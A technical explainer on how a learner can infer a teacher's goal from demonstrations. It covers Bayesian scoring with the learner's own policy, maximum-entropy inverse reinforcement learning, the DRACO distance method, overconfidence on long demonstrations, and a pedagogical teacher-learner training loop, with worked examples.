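# Inferring a Teacher's Goal from Demonstrations: The Learner's Own Policy and Trained Goal Predictors

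## What it means to infer a goal from demonstrations

In goal inference from demonstrations, a learner must work out what a teacher is trying to achieve from a record of what the teacher did. In machine learning, both are usually programs or robots, though psychologists study the same problem in adults and infants. The teacher never states the goal, so the learner has only the teacher's behaviour as evidence, and that behaviour often fits several goals at once.

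*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) illustrates this with three coloured blocks on a table. The green and red blocks are close together, and the blue one is further away. The teacher wants blue next to green and makes the obvious move, carrying blue over to green. This also puts blue near red, so a learner watching can't tell which of the two the teacher wanted it near. If the teacher had instead carried green over to blue, away from red, the learner would have had little doubt about the goal.

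A simulated robot version of this table illustrates the basic terms. A state is the situation at one moment, here the positions and velocities of the robot's gripper and the three blocks. An action is what the robot does next, given by four numbers, three for the gripper's movement and one for its grasp. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a|s,g), also takes the goal g as input, so one policy can stack the blocks or spread them out depending on the goal. A demonstration d is the sequence of states and actions (s₁,a₁), …, (sₙ,aₙ) that the teacher produces. A goal is the outcome the teacher is trying to bring about. Here it is a list of yes-or-no facts about which blocks are close together and which sit on top of others, with 35 possible goals in all. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues use the term goal ambiguity for cases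 like the blue block, where one trajectory reaches at least two goals.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and its ambiguity

Goal inference is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function assigns a number r(s,a) to each action in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes this function, and an algorithm searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

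Inferring a goal from demonstrations is appealing partly because rewards are hard to write by hand. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) gives the examples of a robot arm that should grasp objects safely and a language model that should always be polite. It is very difficult to write a reward for either that never encourages bad behaviour. Inference removes the need to write a reward, but a system that infers the wrong goal will pursue it with whatever skill it has. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that a system has to align its values with those of the people around it to help them without unwarranted risk. A wrong inference may also be hard to notice, since the wrong goal can fit everything the system has seen people do.

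The main difficulty, which Ng and Russell identified at the start and called degeneracy, is that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. The trivial example is a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives a less trivial example, in which an expert keeps returning to a state s₁. From there, its preferred action leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. The reward could be at s₁, but it could equally be at s₂ or s₃, since passing through s₁ gives a 30% chance of landing on either.

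The ambiguity also has a general form, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out in their survey of the field. Take any reward r and any function h that assigns a number to each state. Then build a new reward:

r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + β · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over the states that might come next, and β is the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. The new reward can be very different from the old one but still lead to the same behaviour, because the added terms cancel along any run. Each step adds a discounted h(s′), which the following step subtracts, so only −h of the starting state remains. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same constant, and the best policy stays the best. No number of demonstrations in that one environment can distinguish r from r_h.

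Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the learner has to do. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that a learner can come close to the expert's performance without recovering the expert's reward. The ambiguity is therefore acceptable if the learner only has to do the same task in the same environment. It becomes a problem when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust point out that rewards which imply identical behaviour in one environment can imply different behaviour once actions have different consequences. The blocks example has a simpler version of this problem. If the red and green blocks are moved to opposite ends of the table, a learner that inferred "blue near red" will carry the blue block to the wrong end.

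### What the goal assumption buys, and what it costs

If the learner assumes that the reward always has the form "reach goal g", each goal determines a reward. In the block environment, the agent earns one point for each of the three pairs of blocks arranged as the goal requires. The learner then has only 35 hypotheses to consider instead of an infinite space of functions, and it can score every one. Fixing the reward's form also rules out adding an arbitrary h. The learner can also give an inferred goal directly to its goal-conditioned policy, try to reach it, and check whether it succeeded.

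This is a strong assumption, and it may not be possible to tell from the data if it is false. Rawat and Rust make that point about a related method, and the same caution seems right for goals. The method treats the reward of one reference action in each state as known. If that value is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour perfectly while the estimated rewards are false.

A bare goal doesn't specify how to reach it. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, with trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. A navigation app already has the destination, but the destination alone doesn't capture any of these preferences.

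Goals can also have more structure than a single end state. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) thought that reaching one particular state was too inflexible a model of the goals people attribute to each other. In an experiment that supports this view, they showed 23 participants an agent walking through a simple maze to a marked goal, up to four times from different starting points, and asked which of two paths it would take from a new one. In some conditions the agent kept making a detour through the same spot. A model that allowed one subgoal on the way had a correlation of 0.96 with people's predictions, while a model restricted to one fixed final goal had essentially none (−0.03).

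Always allowing subgoals is a problem because, as Baker and colleagues note, a long enough chain of them can fit any path as closely as one likes. Someone who wanders slightly on the way home, for example, might have intended every deviation. A richer notion of goal brings back some of the ambiguity that the simple notion excluded, and only a preference for simpler goals limits it. Even the simple notion leaves some ambiguity, since the learner watching the blue block has a list of just 35 goals and still can't choose between two of them.

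### Bayes' rule for goals

Since the evidence often leaves several goals standing, it makes sense for the learner to keep a probability for each. The prior P(g) is the probability of goal g before the learner sees the demonstration. The likelihood P(d|g) is the probability that the teacher would produce this demonstration if g were its goal. The posterior P(g|d) is the probability of g afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

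P(g|d) = P(d|g) · P(g) / Σ P(d|g′) · P(g′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible goals g′ and makes the posteriors add up to 1. A goal's posterior probability increases with how plausible the goal was beforehand and how likely it would have made the observed behaviour.

As an example with invented figures, suppose the teacher moving the blocks has one of two goals, "blue near green" or "blue near red", each with a prior of one half. If a teacher with either goal would move the blue block over to the pair with probability 0.6, seeing that move leaves the posterior at one half each. A prior of three quarters for "blue near green" would also stay at three quarters, because a fully ambiguous demonstration leaves the prior unchanged. Now suppose the teacher instead carries the green block over to the blue one, which has probability 0.2 under "blue near green" and 0.01 under "blue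 near red", where it would achieve nothing. With equal priors, the posterior for "blue near green" is 0.2/0.21, or about 95%. This second demonstration is less likely than the first under either goal, but it is far more informative because the likelihoods affect the posterior only through their ratio.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues use a uniform prior by default, and their learner either picks the most probable goal or samples one from the posterior.

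This requires a value for P(d|g). The learner can get one by modelling how the teacher behaves for each goal, and can then infer the goal with Bayes' rule. The model might be a planning algorithm that computes sensible actions, or it might be the learner's own goal-conditioned policy. With its own policy, the learner calculates how likely it would have been to act as the teacher did under each goal. This is own-policy inference, which Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call Bayesian Goal Inference (BGI).

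The alternative is to skip the model of behaviour and train a separate neural network, a goal predictor, to infer goals from demonstrations, using examples whose goals are known. Rawat and Rust mention an early related approach, ToMnet (2018), a network that learns to model other agents without recovering an explicit reward function.

A learner that infers the goal by inverting a model of behaviour can change its prior at will and consider a goal for which it has no labelled example, but its answer is only as good as the assumption that the teacher acts like the model. A trained goal predictor does not need this assumption, but it does need labelled examples, and its answers will depend on the mixture of goals and teachers in those examples.

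### Where the ideas come from

Ramachandran and Amir introduced the Bayesian treatment of rewards, which returns a probability distribution over reward functions instead of the single function that earlier methods returned. Their likelihood makes the expert's choice of action a in state s proportional to exp(α · Q\*(s,a)), where Q\* is the best total reward still obtainable after taking a. The parameter α expresses confidence in the expert's competence. At α = 0 every action is equally likely, so a demonstration carries no information, while at high α the expert almost always takes the best action. This lets the method learn from a fallible expert and from a partial record of its behaviour. For planning problems, Ramachandran and Amir also proposed a prior under which most states have low rewards and a few have high ones. This is a soft version of the goal assumption.

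Baker and colleagues brought the same kind of inversion to psychology and called it inverse planning. Their observer assumes that agents plan roughly rationally, with some noise, and works backwards from the actions to the goal. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched agents move through a maze with three marked goals and rated along the way how likely each goal was. When an agent walked around a solid wall on a route that suited goals A and B about equally, participants rated the two about equally. When the wall had a gap and the agent took the same route, they rated B lower, because an agent heading for B would have cut through. In the model, the walk is likewise probable under B without the gap and improbable with it.

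According to the simulation theory of mind, people understand others by imagining themselves in their situation and simulating their mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk psychology as mental simulation* (2017) traces the idea to David Hume and Adam Smith's work on sympathy, and dates the modern theory to two 1986 articles, one by Robert Gordon and one by Jane Heal. Both articles attacked the rival "theory theory", which holds that people interpret others using a body of beliefs about how minds work. Inverse planning is closer to theory theory, since its observer uses a general theory of rational agents. Own-policy inference is much closer to simulation, because the learner uses its own policy to stand in for the teacher's.

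### A robot that learned from itself first

In *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (2015), Chung, Friesen and colleagues implemented this idea in a robot. They started from the "Like-Me" hypothesis of the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, a co-author, that children interpret other people through models learned from their own experience. In one experiment supporting this hypothesis, 12-month-old infants followed the "gaze" of a blindfolded adult who turned towards an object, but most stopped doing so after trying on an opaque blindfold themselves.

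The robot was an arm with a gripper, and its task was to move three toys (a pear, a lemon and a miniature broiled chicken) to the left side of a table, to the right side, or off the table. It had six actions, a "place" and a "push" for each destination. First it experimented alone, with ten trials of each action from each starting position for each toy, and estimated how often each action led to each result. From these estimates it derived a policy, which gives the actions likely to achieve a given goal. Then it watched a person move a toy and recorded only where the toy started and finished. It computed the posterior over goals by summing over all of its own actions that could have produced the change, so the person's hand and the robot's gripper did not have to work the same way.

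The robot inferred the right goal in all 12 cases, which covered four changes of position for each of the three toys. Chung and colleagues then compared acting on the inferred goal with copying the person's movement, using success rates calculated from the robot's learned probabilities. When a person picked up and placed the pear, copying would succeed 22.5% of the time, because the gripper was bad at picking up pears. If the robot chose its own best action for the same goal, it would succeed 67.5% of the time, or 82.5% if it could also ask for help when it expected to fail more often than not. When the person pushed the pear, copying and pursuing the goal would both succeed 67.5% of the time.

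They also simulated the blindfold experiment with 60 artificial agents. As with the infants, only those with blindfold experience, 20 of the agents, tended not to follow a blindfolded mentor. This shows that self-experience is enough to produce the effect. It is weaker evidence that the effect arises this way in infants, because the modellers had built in a variable for the blindfold.

The perfect score on the table is less impressive than it sounds, because each demonstration was a single step, a toy could end up in only three places, and its final position more or less revealed the goal. The blue block is a harder case because its final position satisfies both candidate goals. The learner has to infer the goal from the actions along the way, which requires a likelihood for the whole sequence.

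## Using the learner's own policy to score each goal

A demonstration alternates between the teacher's choices and the environment's responses, and its probability is a product with one factor for each. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula for a single policy. With a goal added, it becomes:

P(d|g) = P(s₁) · ∏ π(aᵢ|sᵢ,g) · P(sᵢ₊₁|sᵢ,aᵢ)

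Here ∏ stands for the product over all steps, P(s₁) is the probability of the starting state, and P(sᵢ₊₁|sᵢ,aᵢ) is the probability that the environment moves to the next recorded state after action aᵢ.

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues simplify this by assuming a deterministic environment, where an action in a given state always has the same result and every transition factor is 1. The inference doesn't need that assumption. If the blue block slips out of the gripper one time in ten, a slip contributes a factor of 0.1 whether the teacher wanted blue near green or blue near red. The 0.1 appears in the numerator of Bayes' rule and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The starting state cancels too, as long as nobody chose it with the goal in mind. What remains is:

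P(g|d) ∝ P(g) · ∏ π(aᵢ|sᵢ,g)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The learner can score a demonstration without a model of how the environment behaves by using its own policy as π. Randomness in the environment still affects the score indirectly, because it shaped the policy during training.

The transition probabilities cancel only if the learner sees the teacher's actions. If the recording contains only states, the learner has to sum π(a|s,g) · P(s′|s,a) over every action that could have led from one state to the next. The transition probabilities are then inside a sum that differs from goal to goal, so they no longer cancel. The toy-moving robot of Chung and colleagues observed only states, so it first had to estimate the effects of its own actions.

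### The procedure

In practice the learner adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities:

1. Start each goal's score at log P(g).
2. For each step of the demonstration and each goal, give the recorded state and the goal to the policy, and add log π(aᵢ|sᵢ,g) to that goal's score.
3. Subtract the highest score from all the scores, take exponentials, and divide by their sum. The results are the posterior probabilities.

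Without logarithms, the product of many probabilities soon becomes too small for a computer to represent. If each of 100 actions has a probability of 0.1, the product is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which the single-precision arithmetic common in neural networks rounds to zero. The sum of the logs is about −230, which single precision handles easily. Subtracting the highest score in the last step prevents the same problem.

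In the block environment, which has 35 goals and 100-step demonstrations, this takes 3,500 policy evaluations per demonstration. It requires no further training and no demonstrations with known goals. Because the scores are running totals, the learner can also stop after any step and compute a posterior for the demonstration so far.

### A worked example with two balls

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also built a toy task, "Draw two balls", small enough to work through by hand. An agent draws two balls, one after the other, from a bucket of orange, pink and purple ones. Orange then orange achieves goal 1, and so does pink then orange. Orange then pink achieves both goal 1 and goal 2. No other pair achieves a goal.

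Suppose, with invented figures, that the learner's policy for goal 1 draws each of the three successful pairs a third of the time, while its policy for goal 2 always draws orange then pink. It now sees a teacher draw orange then pink. With equal priors:

P(goal 2|d) = 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4

The draw achieves both goals, so a learner that looked only at the outcome would still give each goal a probability of one half. With the policy, the learner can also consider what the teacher might have done instead. A teacher with goal 1 had two other ways to succeed and would have used one of them two-thirds of the time, while a teacher with goal 2 had no other way to succeed.

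Updating after each ball gives the same answer. The first orange ball has probability 2/3 under goal 1 and 1 under goal 2, which raises the probability of goal 2 from 1/2 to 3/5. After an orange ball, pink has probability 1/2 under goal 1 and 1 under goal 2, which raises the probability of goal 2 to 3/4.

The learner can act on this posterior by picking the most likely goal or by sampling one in proportion to the probabilities. If the teacher has each goal half the time and acts exactly like the learner, a learner that picks is right 83% of the time (5/6), while one that samples is right 75% of the time. (In the experiment, a trained naive teacher inferred its own goal correctly 82% of the time, though its policy may not have had these exact probabilities.) But picking concentrates the errors. A learner that picks will always misread a teacher that pursues goal 1 by drawing orange then pink,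 whereas one that samples will get it right one time in four. Sampling may suit a learner that gets feedback and can try again, but a learner with only one attempt should pick the most likely goal.

### Why easy goals don't win by default

Scoring each goal by the reward the demonstration earned under it would be simpler, but this can fail when some goals have larger rewards than others. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, where they reuse an agent's past attempts by labelling each with the task it suited best. One of the two tasks in the example is easier and has larger rewards, so labelling by highest reward puts every attempt under that task.

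The correction they use comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In this model, a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward. For a deterministic environment:

P(d|g) = exp(R_g(d)) / Z(g)

R_g(d) is the total reward that the demonstration earns under goal g. Z(g), the partition function, is the sum of exp(R_g) over every path the teacher could have taken. Z is large for a goal with high rewards or many rewarding paths, which makes any single path count for less. With Bayes' rule, the posterior becomes:

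P(g|d) ∝ P(g) · exp(R_g(d) − log Z(g))

Z(g) is usually hard to compute, because there are far too many paths to add up. A suitably trained policy already contains it. The policy has to be soft-optimal, which means that it maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, a small payment for keeping its choices random. For such a policy, Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, derive a simple relation. With reward and bonus weighted equally, it is:

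log π(a|s,g) = Q_g(s,a) − V_g(s)

V_g(s) is the best total of reward and bonus still obtainable from state s, and Q_g(s,a) is the total still obtainable once the agent has chosen a. If the environment is deterministic and later rewards count in full, Q_g(s,a) is just the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. Each step of the demonstration then contributes:

log π(aᵢ|sᵢ,g) = r_g(sᵢ,aᵢ) + V_g(sᵢ₊₁) − V_g(sᵢ)

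When the learner adds up the steps, each intermediate V appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The value after the final step is zero if the episode is over. This leaves:

Σ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ,g) = R_g(d) − V_g(s₁)

The starting value V_g(s₁) equals log Z(g), an identity that Eysenbach and colleagues also use. The own-policy score is therefore the reward collected minus what a good agent could have expected from the start, and the posterior equals the one from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

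The two-ball example shows this if a successful pair earns a reward of 0 and a failed pair earns minus infinity. Three pairs achieve goal 1 and one pair achieves goal 2, so Z is 3 for goal 1 and 1 for goal 2. The soft-optimal policy for goal 1 draws each successful pair a third of the time, as assumed above. Orange then pink earns the same reward under both goals, so the difference between the goals' probabilities, 1/4 and 3/4, comes entirely from Z.

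If the demonstration stops before the teacher has finished, the value of the last state stays in the sum. The score then compares how promising the goal looks now with how promising it looked at the start. Ziebart and colleagues applied the same idea to taxi journeys around Pittsburgh, using a model fitted to the routes of 25 drivers. In one example with five candidate destinations, a taxi heads west. The probabilities of the three eastern destinations fall because heading west is a very inefficient way to reach them. The other two fit the route about equally well, so their relative probabilities depend mostly on the prior.

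*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that leaving out Z can lead to the wrong answer even if the learner has mastered every possible task. Its example has two states. In the first, one action stays put and the other moves to the second state half the time. The second state has no exit. The demonstrator always tries to move, but if later steps count for little (a discount factor below 2/3), its discounted time is mostly in the first state. The forward-backward representation, which infers reward from where the demonstrator spends its time, therefore infers that the first state is rewarding and imitates the demonstrator by staying there. Own-policy inference avoids this mistake because a learner whose goal was the first state would have stayed, so every attempt to leave is evidence that the goal is the second.

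A discount factor below 2/3 is unusual, and Caselles-Dupré and colleagues use 0.99. With that value, the same failure occurs only if an action succeeds less than about 1% of the time. This is rare in a two-state world but more common in a large environment where the goal takes a long time to reach.

### Where the equivalence is only approximate

The algebra assumes that the environment is deterministic. In a random environment, Q_g includes the average value of the possible next states, but the teacher may end up in a state that is better or worse than average. The own-policy score excludes this luck, so a teacher that reaches for the green block and drops it gets the same credit for the reach as one that holds on. Scoring whole paths by exponentiated reward would include it. Gleave and Toyer describe a related fault in the original maximum-entropy approach, which is biased towards actions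 with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. For random environments they recommend the "causal" version, which counts only the randomness in the agent's choices, and own-policy inference agrees with that version.

Real policies are also only roughly soft-optimal. The block-stacking agents learned with soft actor-critic, which includes an entropy bonus, so the interpretation is reasonable for them. But they weight the bonus at 0.2, which makes the policy more deterministic than in the equations above. With a discount factor of 0.99, the intermediate values don't fully cancel, and 1% of each stays in the sum. The neural network also introduces errors.

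The entropy bonus also changes the posterior over goals. Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood, described earlier, scores each action by the best reward obtainable afterwards, with no bonus for having several ways to succeed. In the ball task, a policy based on these scores for goal 1 would treat orange and pink as equally good first draws and choose each half the time. After orange, it would choose evenly between the two balls that work. Orange then pink would therefore have a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/3, and the posterior for goal 2 would be 4/5 instead of 3/4.

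Ziebart and colleagues call this label bias and consider it a defect, since paths with equal rewards get unequal probabilities because of where they branch. They compared the two models on taxi trips held out from training. The maximum-entropy model's predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action model. The average log probability of the real routes was −6.85 under the maximum-entropy model and −7.91 under the action-by-action model, so a typical real route was nearly three times as probable under the first. This supports the maximum-entropy model for taxi drivers, who may well compare whole routes. But for a teacher that chooses one ball at a time, 4/5 is the correct posterior.

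### Continuous actions

The block-moving robot's actions are four real numbers, and the probability of any exact set of real numbers is zero. The policy instead outputs a normal distribution for each number, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The right score is the probability density, the height of the bell curve at the recorded action:

log π(a|s,g) = −½ Σ ((aⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ)² − Σ log σⱼ + constant

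The sums run over the four components j. The first term penalises actions far from what the policy would have done, measured in standard deviations. The second penalises policies that spread probability over a wide range of actions. A density can exceed 1, but this doesn't affect the comparison between goals. The probability of landing in a tiny interval around the action is the density times the interval's width, which is the same for all goals and so cancels.

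In their appendix, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues instead define the score as the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, which they describe as the "probability of observing a value given the parameters of the distribution". The cumulative function gives the probability of a value at or below the one observed, and used alone it is not a likelihood. The table compares the cumulative function with the likelihood for a recorded action of 0 and policies with a standard deviation of 1.

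| Mean of the policy's distribution | Density at 0 | Cumulative value at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| −4 | 0.0001 | 0.99997 |

The density is highest for the policy whose mean is 0, and it falls off equally on both sides. The cumulative value keeps rising as the policy's mean moves further below the action. With means of 0 and −2, the cumulative value is nearly twice as high for the wrong goal, and over ten such steps the ratio would grow to about 800 to 1.

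A sound way to use the cumulative function is to take the difference between its values just above and just below the action. This gives the probability of a small interval and ranks goals almost exactly as the density does. The appendix has no formula, so the experiments may have used this version. The released code would show whether they did, but the repository was not accessible. The best learner identified about 85% of goals, where guessing among 35 would get 3%, which is some evidence against a serious fault. A serious fault is still possible, because the agents rewarded for correct inferences could have adapted their behaviour to an imperfect score.

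### DRACO: distances in place of likelihoods

Researchers in goal recognition, a neighbouring field that grew out of automated planning, have tried replacing the likelihood with a measure of distance. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) introduced DRACO, which learns a separate policy for each goal by training in a simulator. A policy can be suboptimal as long as it resembles the observed agent's behaviour for its own goal more than the agent's behaviour for any other.

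For continuous actions, DRACO can use either of two distances. The z-score distance, |a − μ|/σ, is the number of standard deviations between the recorded action and the policy's mean. The Wasserstein distance measures the work needed to turn one distribution into another, which for a single recorded action is the average gap between that action and the actions the policy would take. DRACO estimates this average from one action sampled from the policy. It averages the chosen distance over the steps of the demonstration to get a distance Δ_g for each goal. A softmin then gives each goal a probability proportional to exp(−Δ_g), so goals with shorter distances get higher probabilities.

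The z-score is close to the first term of the log density but omits the log σ term, which gives an advantage to policies with a large standard deviation σ. Suppose the recorded action is 0, policy A has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and policy B has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The z-score is 2 for A and 1.5 for B, and the lower score favours B. The density is 0.22 for A and 0.06 for B, and the average gap is about 0.5 for A and 3.1 for B, so both favour A.

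Nageris and colleagues' results fit this. On a simulated robot arm reaching for one of two to four spheres, the Wasserstein distance did slightly better when the policies had trained for fewer than 125,000 episodes, and the z-score did better from 150,000 episodes on. They attribute this to the policy's standard deviation taking longer to settle. The Wasserstein distance also did better when more than half of the observations were missing, or when the observed agent's actions were noisy.

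The observed agents had learned with a different algorithm from DRACO's, so the results did not depend on a shared learning algorithm. On the robot arm, DRACO generally matched or beat GRAQL, an earlier method that stores a table of action values for each goal, so it must divide the continuous space into cells. DRACO's training took about 14 minutes on average, compared with more than 18 hours for GRAQL.

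The second test was a grid world with discrete actions, where DRACO compared distributions using another standard measure, the KL divergence. With half or more of the observations available, DRACO, GRAQL and a classical planner all had perfect scores. With only 10% available, DRACO remained perfect on a two-goal problem, while GRAQL's F-score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as the maximum) was 0.75 and the planner's was 0.67. On a grid with lava, however, DRACO scored 0.60 and the planner 0.87, an exception to Nageris and colleagues' claim that DRACO dominates both other methods at low observability.

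The lava problem also shows why a method's confidence should be checked against its accuracy. Nageris and colleagues consider it a strength that DRACO separates its first choice from the runner-up more clearly than rival methods do. With 10% of observations on the lava grid, the runner-up had on average only about a fifth of the first choice's probability, yet DRACO identified the right goal just 60% of the time. There were only ten test cases, but DRACO's confidence was too high for this level of accuracy.

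### Overconfidence on long demonstrations

The likelihood of a demonstration is the product of its action probabilities, so errors in those probabilities multiply over steps. Suppose two goals explain a 100-step demonstration equally well, but the learner's policy overestimates the probability of each action under the wrong goal by 5%. The likelihood ratio between the goals is then off by a factor of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. With equal priors, the learner assigns the wrong goal a posterior probability of more than 99% instead of 50%.

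It takes only a small shift in the policy's mean, a twentieth of a standard deviation, to cause a 5% error for an action one standard deviation from the mean. These errors are harmful because they all go in the same direction. If each step were off by 5% in a random direction, most of the errors would cancel, and after 100 steps the ratio would typically be off by a factor of less than 2. But a trained policy's errors are unlikely to be that independent. If a robot pursuing one goal approaches blocks slightly faster than the teacher does, it will do so throughout the approach.

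Errors of this size can also outweigh good evidence. In the earlier example with three blocks, the teacher's decision to carry green over to blue favoured "blue near green" by 20 to 1. If the other steps are uninformative but contribute a bias of 130 to 1 the other way, the correct goal ends up with a probability of about 13%. Demonstrations in the block environment always run for 100 steps, which the experimenters chose to give the teacher enough time to reach the goal. In some, the teacher may spend many of those steps holding a finished arrangement. These steps add little information about the goal, but the bias can still build up.

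DRACO's averaging prevents this build-up. If one goal's average distance is 0.8 and another's is 1.0, the softmin gives the first goal a probability of 55%, whether the demonstration has ten steps or a thousand. That probability ought to be higher after a thousand steps, because more consistent evidence should make an observer surer.

The usual compromise is a temperature T, which divides the total log likelihood before the prior comes in:

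score(g) = log P(g) + (1/T) · Σ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ,g)

T = 1 is ordinary Bayesian inference, and setting T to the number of steps averages the log-likelihood over those steps. At T = 10, the spurious factor of 130 shrinks to 1.6, but the genuine factor of 20 also shrinks to 1.35, so temperature weakens true and false evidence alike. With equal priors, it never changes which goal ranks first. It makes the probabilities better calibrated, which helps a learner that samples goals or asks for help when unsure, but not one that always picks the most likely goal. Choosing T well also requires some demonstrations with known goals, to check whether goals given 80% probability are right 80% of the time.

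### Actions the policy never takes

At the opposite extreme, a single step can rule out a goal. In the ball example, the policy for goal 2 never draws pink first. If a teacher with goal 2 draws pink first by mistake, the likelihood of goal 2 becomes zero and stays zero whatever the teacher does next. If every goal's policy gives zero probability to some step in the demonstration, the posterior is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Dividing the log-likelihood by a temperature doesn't help, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and remains so at any finite temperature.

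A normal density never reaches zero, but an extreme action has a similar effect. An action ten standard deviations from the mean lowers the log likelihood by 50, whereas the whole 100-step bias above lowers it by about 5, so one jerk of the gripper can outweigh the rest of the demonstration.

One remedy is a noise floor, which assumes that the teacher acts at random with some small probability ε:

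π′(a|s,g) = (1 − ε) · π(a|s,g) + ε · u(a)

Here u is a uniform distribution over the possible actions. If we apply this to the nine possible pairs of balls with an ε of 0.1, pink then orange has a probability of 0.011 under goal 2 and 0.311 under goal 1. The probability of goal 2 falls to about 3% but can still recover if the teacher draws again. This minimum probability also limits how far any single step can move the posterior. The neural-network policies in DRACO already give unexpected actions a tiny probability instead of zero, and Nageris and colleagues partly attribute the system's tolerance of missing observations to this.

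The entropy bonus is another remedy, applied during training. Gleave and Toyer explain that it lets the model treat a poor action as a random mistake, so every demonstration has some chance of occurring. Suppose success in the ball task is worth 3 and failure is worth 0, instead of being infinitely bad. The soft-optimal policy for goal 2 now draws pink then orange 3.6% of the time. After seeing that pair, the learner gives goal 2 a probability of about 10%. However, good demonstrations become weaker evidence, and orange then pink now raises the probability of goal 2 to only 70% instead of 75%.

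A noise floor and an entropy bonus both treat the teacher's departures from the policy as random. They protect the learner from the teacher's slips, but much less from consistently different habits, because those push the score in the same direction at every step.

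## Training teacher and learner so that behaviour reveals the goal

Training can make the learner behave more like the teacher, and it can also make the teacher's goal easier to infer from its actions. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues try to do both with a two-phase algorithm. First, the teacher learns by itself to reach every goal. Then a new learner learns from a mix of the teacher's demonstrations and its own practice.

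### The two phases, line by line

The teacher starts with an untrained policy and a list containing a single goal. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a goal at random from its list.
2. It runs its policy for that goal and records the trajectory and the goal it actually achieved.
3. If it is a pedagogical teacher and it achieved the goal it was after, it infers the goal from its own trajectory, as if it were watching someone else. If the answer is right, it adds a bonus to the trajectory's reward.
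4. It stores the trajectory in its replay buffer, the memory of past attempts that it trains on, and adds the achieved goal to its list if the goal is new.
5. It updates its policy by reinforcement learning.

A naive teacher skips step 3. When the teacher can reach all the goals, the learner starts with its own untrained policy and its own one-goal list, and the two of them repeat a longer cycle:

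1. The teacher picks a goal from the learner's list and demonstrates it.
2. The learner infers the goal from the demonstration, using its own policy to score each candidate.
3. The teacher tells the learner whether the answer is right. If it is, the learner stores the demonstration in its replay buffer. If not, the demonstration is lost.
4. The learner runs its policy for the goal it inferred, whether or not the inference was right, and records the result.
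5. If it is a pragmatic learner and it achieved the goal it was attempting, it infers the goal from its own trajectory and adds a bonus if the answer is right.
6. It stores its trajectory, adds any newly achieved goal to the list, and updates its policy.

A literal learner skips step 5. Apart from the first goal, the teacher demonstrates only goals that the learner has already achieved at least once, so the demonstrations help the learner reach known goals reliably but don't introduce it to new ones.

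The learner can still benefit from practising a wrongly inferred goal because it uses hindsight experience replay, which relabels an attempt with the goal it happened to achieve. A failure at one goal can therefore count as a success at another. When the learner infers the wrong goal, it mainly loses the benefit of the demonstration.

### The loop between inferring and learning

In this algorithm, the learner's policy and the demonstrations it keeps affect each other. An untrained policy acts much the same whatever the goal, so at first the learner's inferences are little better than guesses. A learner guessing among all 35 goals of the block environment would keep about 3% of demonstrations.

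Each demonstration the learner keeps strongly influences its policy. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues give demonstrations a reward of 4, one more than the maximum the learner can earn in the environment, and draw half of the training data from them. This moves the learner's policy towards the teacher's, so the teacher's next demonstration becomes more probable under the right goal and the learner keeps more of the demonstrations it sees.

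The same loop can also limit what the learner learns. The learner keeps the demonstrations it can already interpret and discards those in which the teacher acts differently from how it would have acted, which are often the ones it could learn most from. If the learner associates a certain approach to the blocks with the wrong goal, it will keep discarding the evidence against that association, and only its own practice can correct the error.

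If the teacher named the goal, the learner could use every demonstration. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues don't let the teacher do this because people often have to work out each other's goals in real life. The algorithm allows only one guess per demonstration, although yes-or-no feedback would let the learner rule out the rejected goal and try its next best guess.

### A reward for inferring one's own goal

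The bonus for a correct self-inference is 1, on top of an environment reward of up to 3. This bonus gives some ways of reaching a goal a higher total reward than others. If an agent can reach a goal by two routes but would infer the right goal from only one of them, it gradually shifts to that one. The agent receives the bonus only when it has reached the goal, so it can't get the bonus by signalling instead of doing the task.

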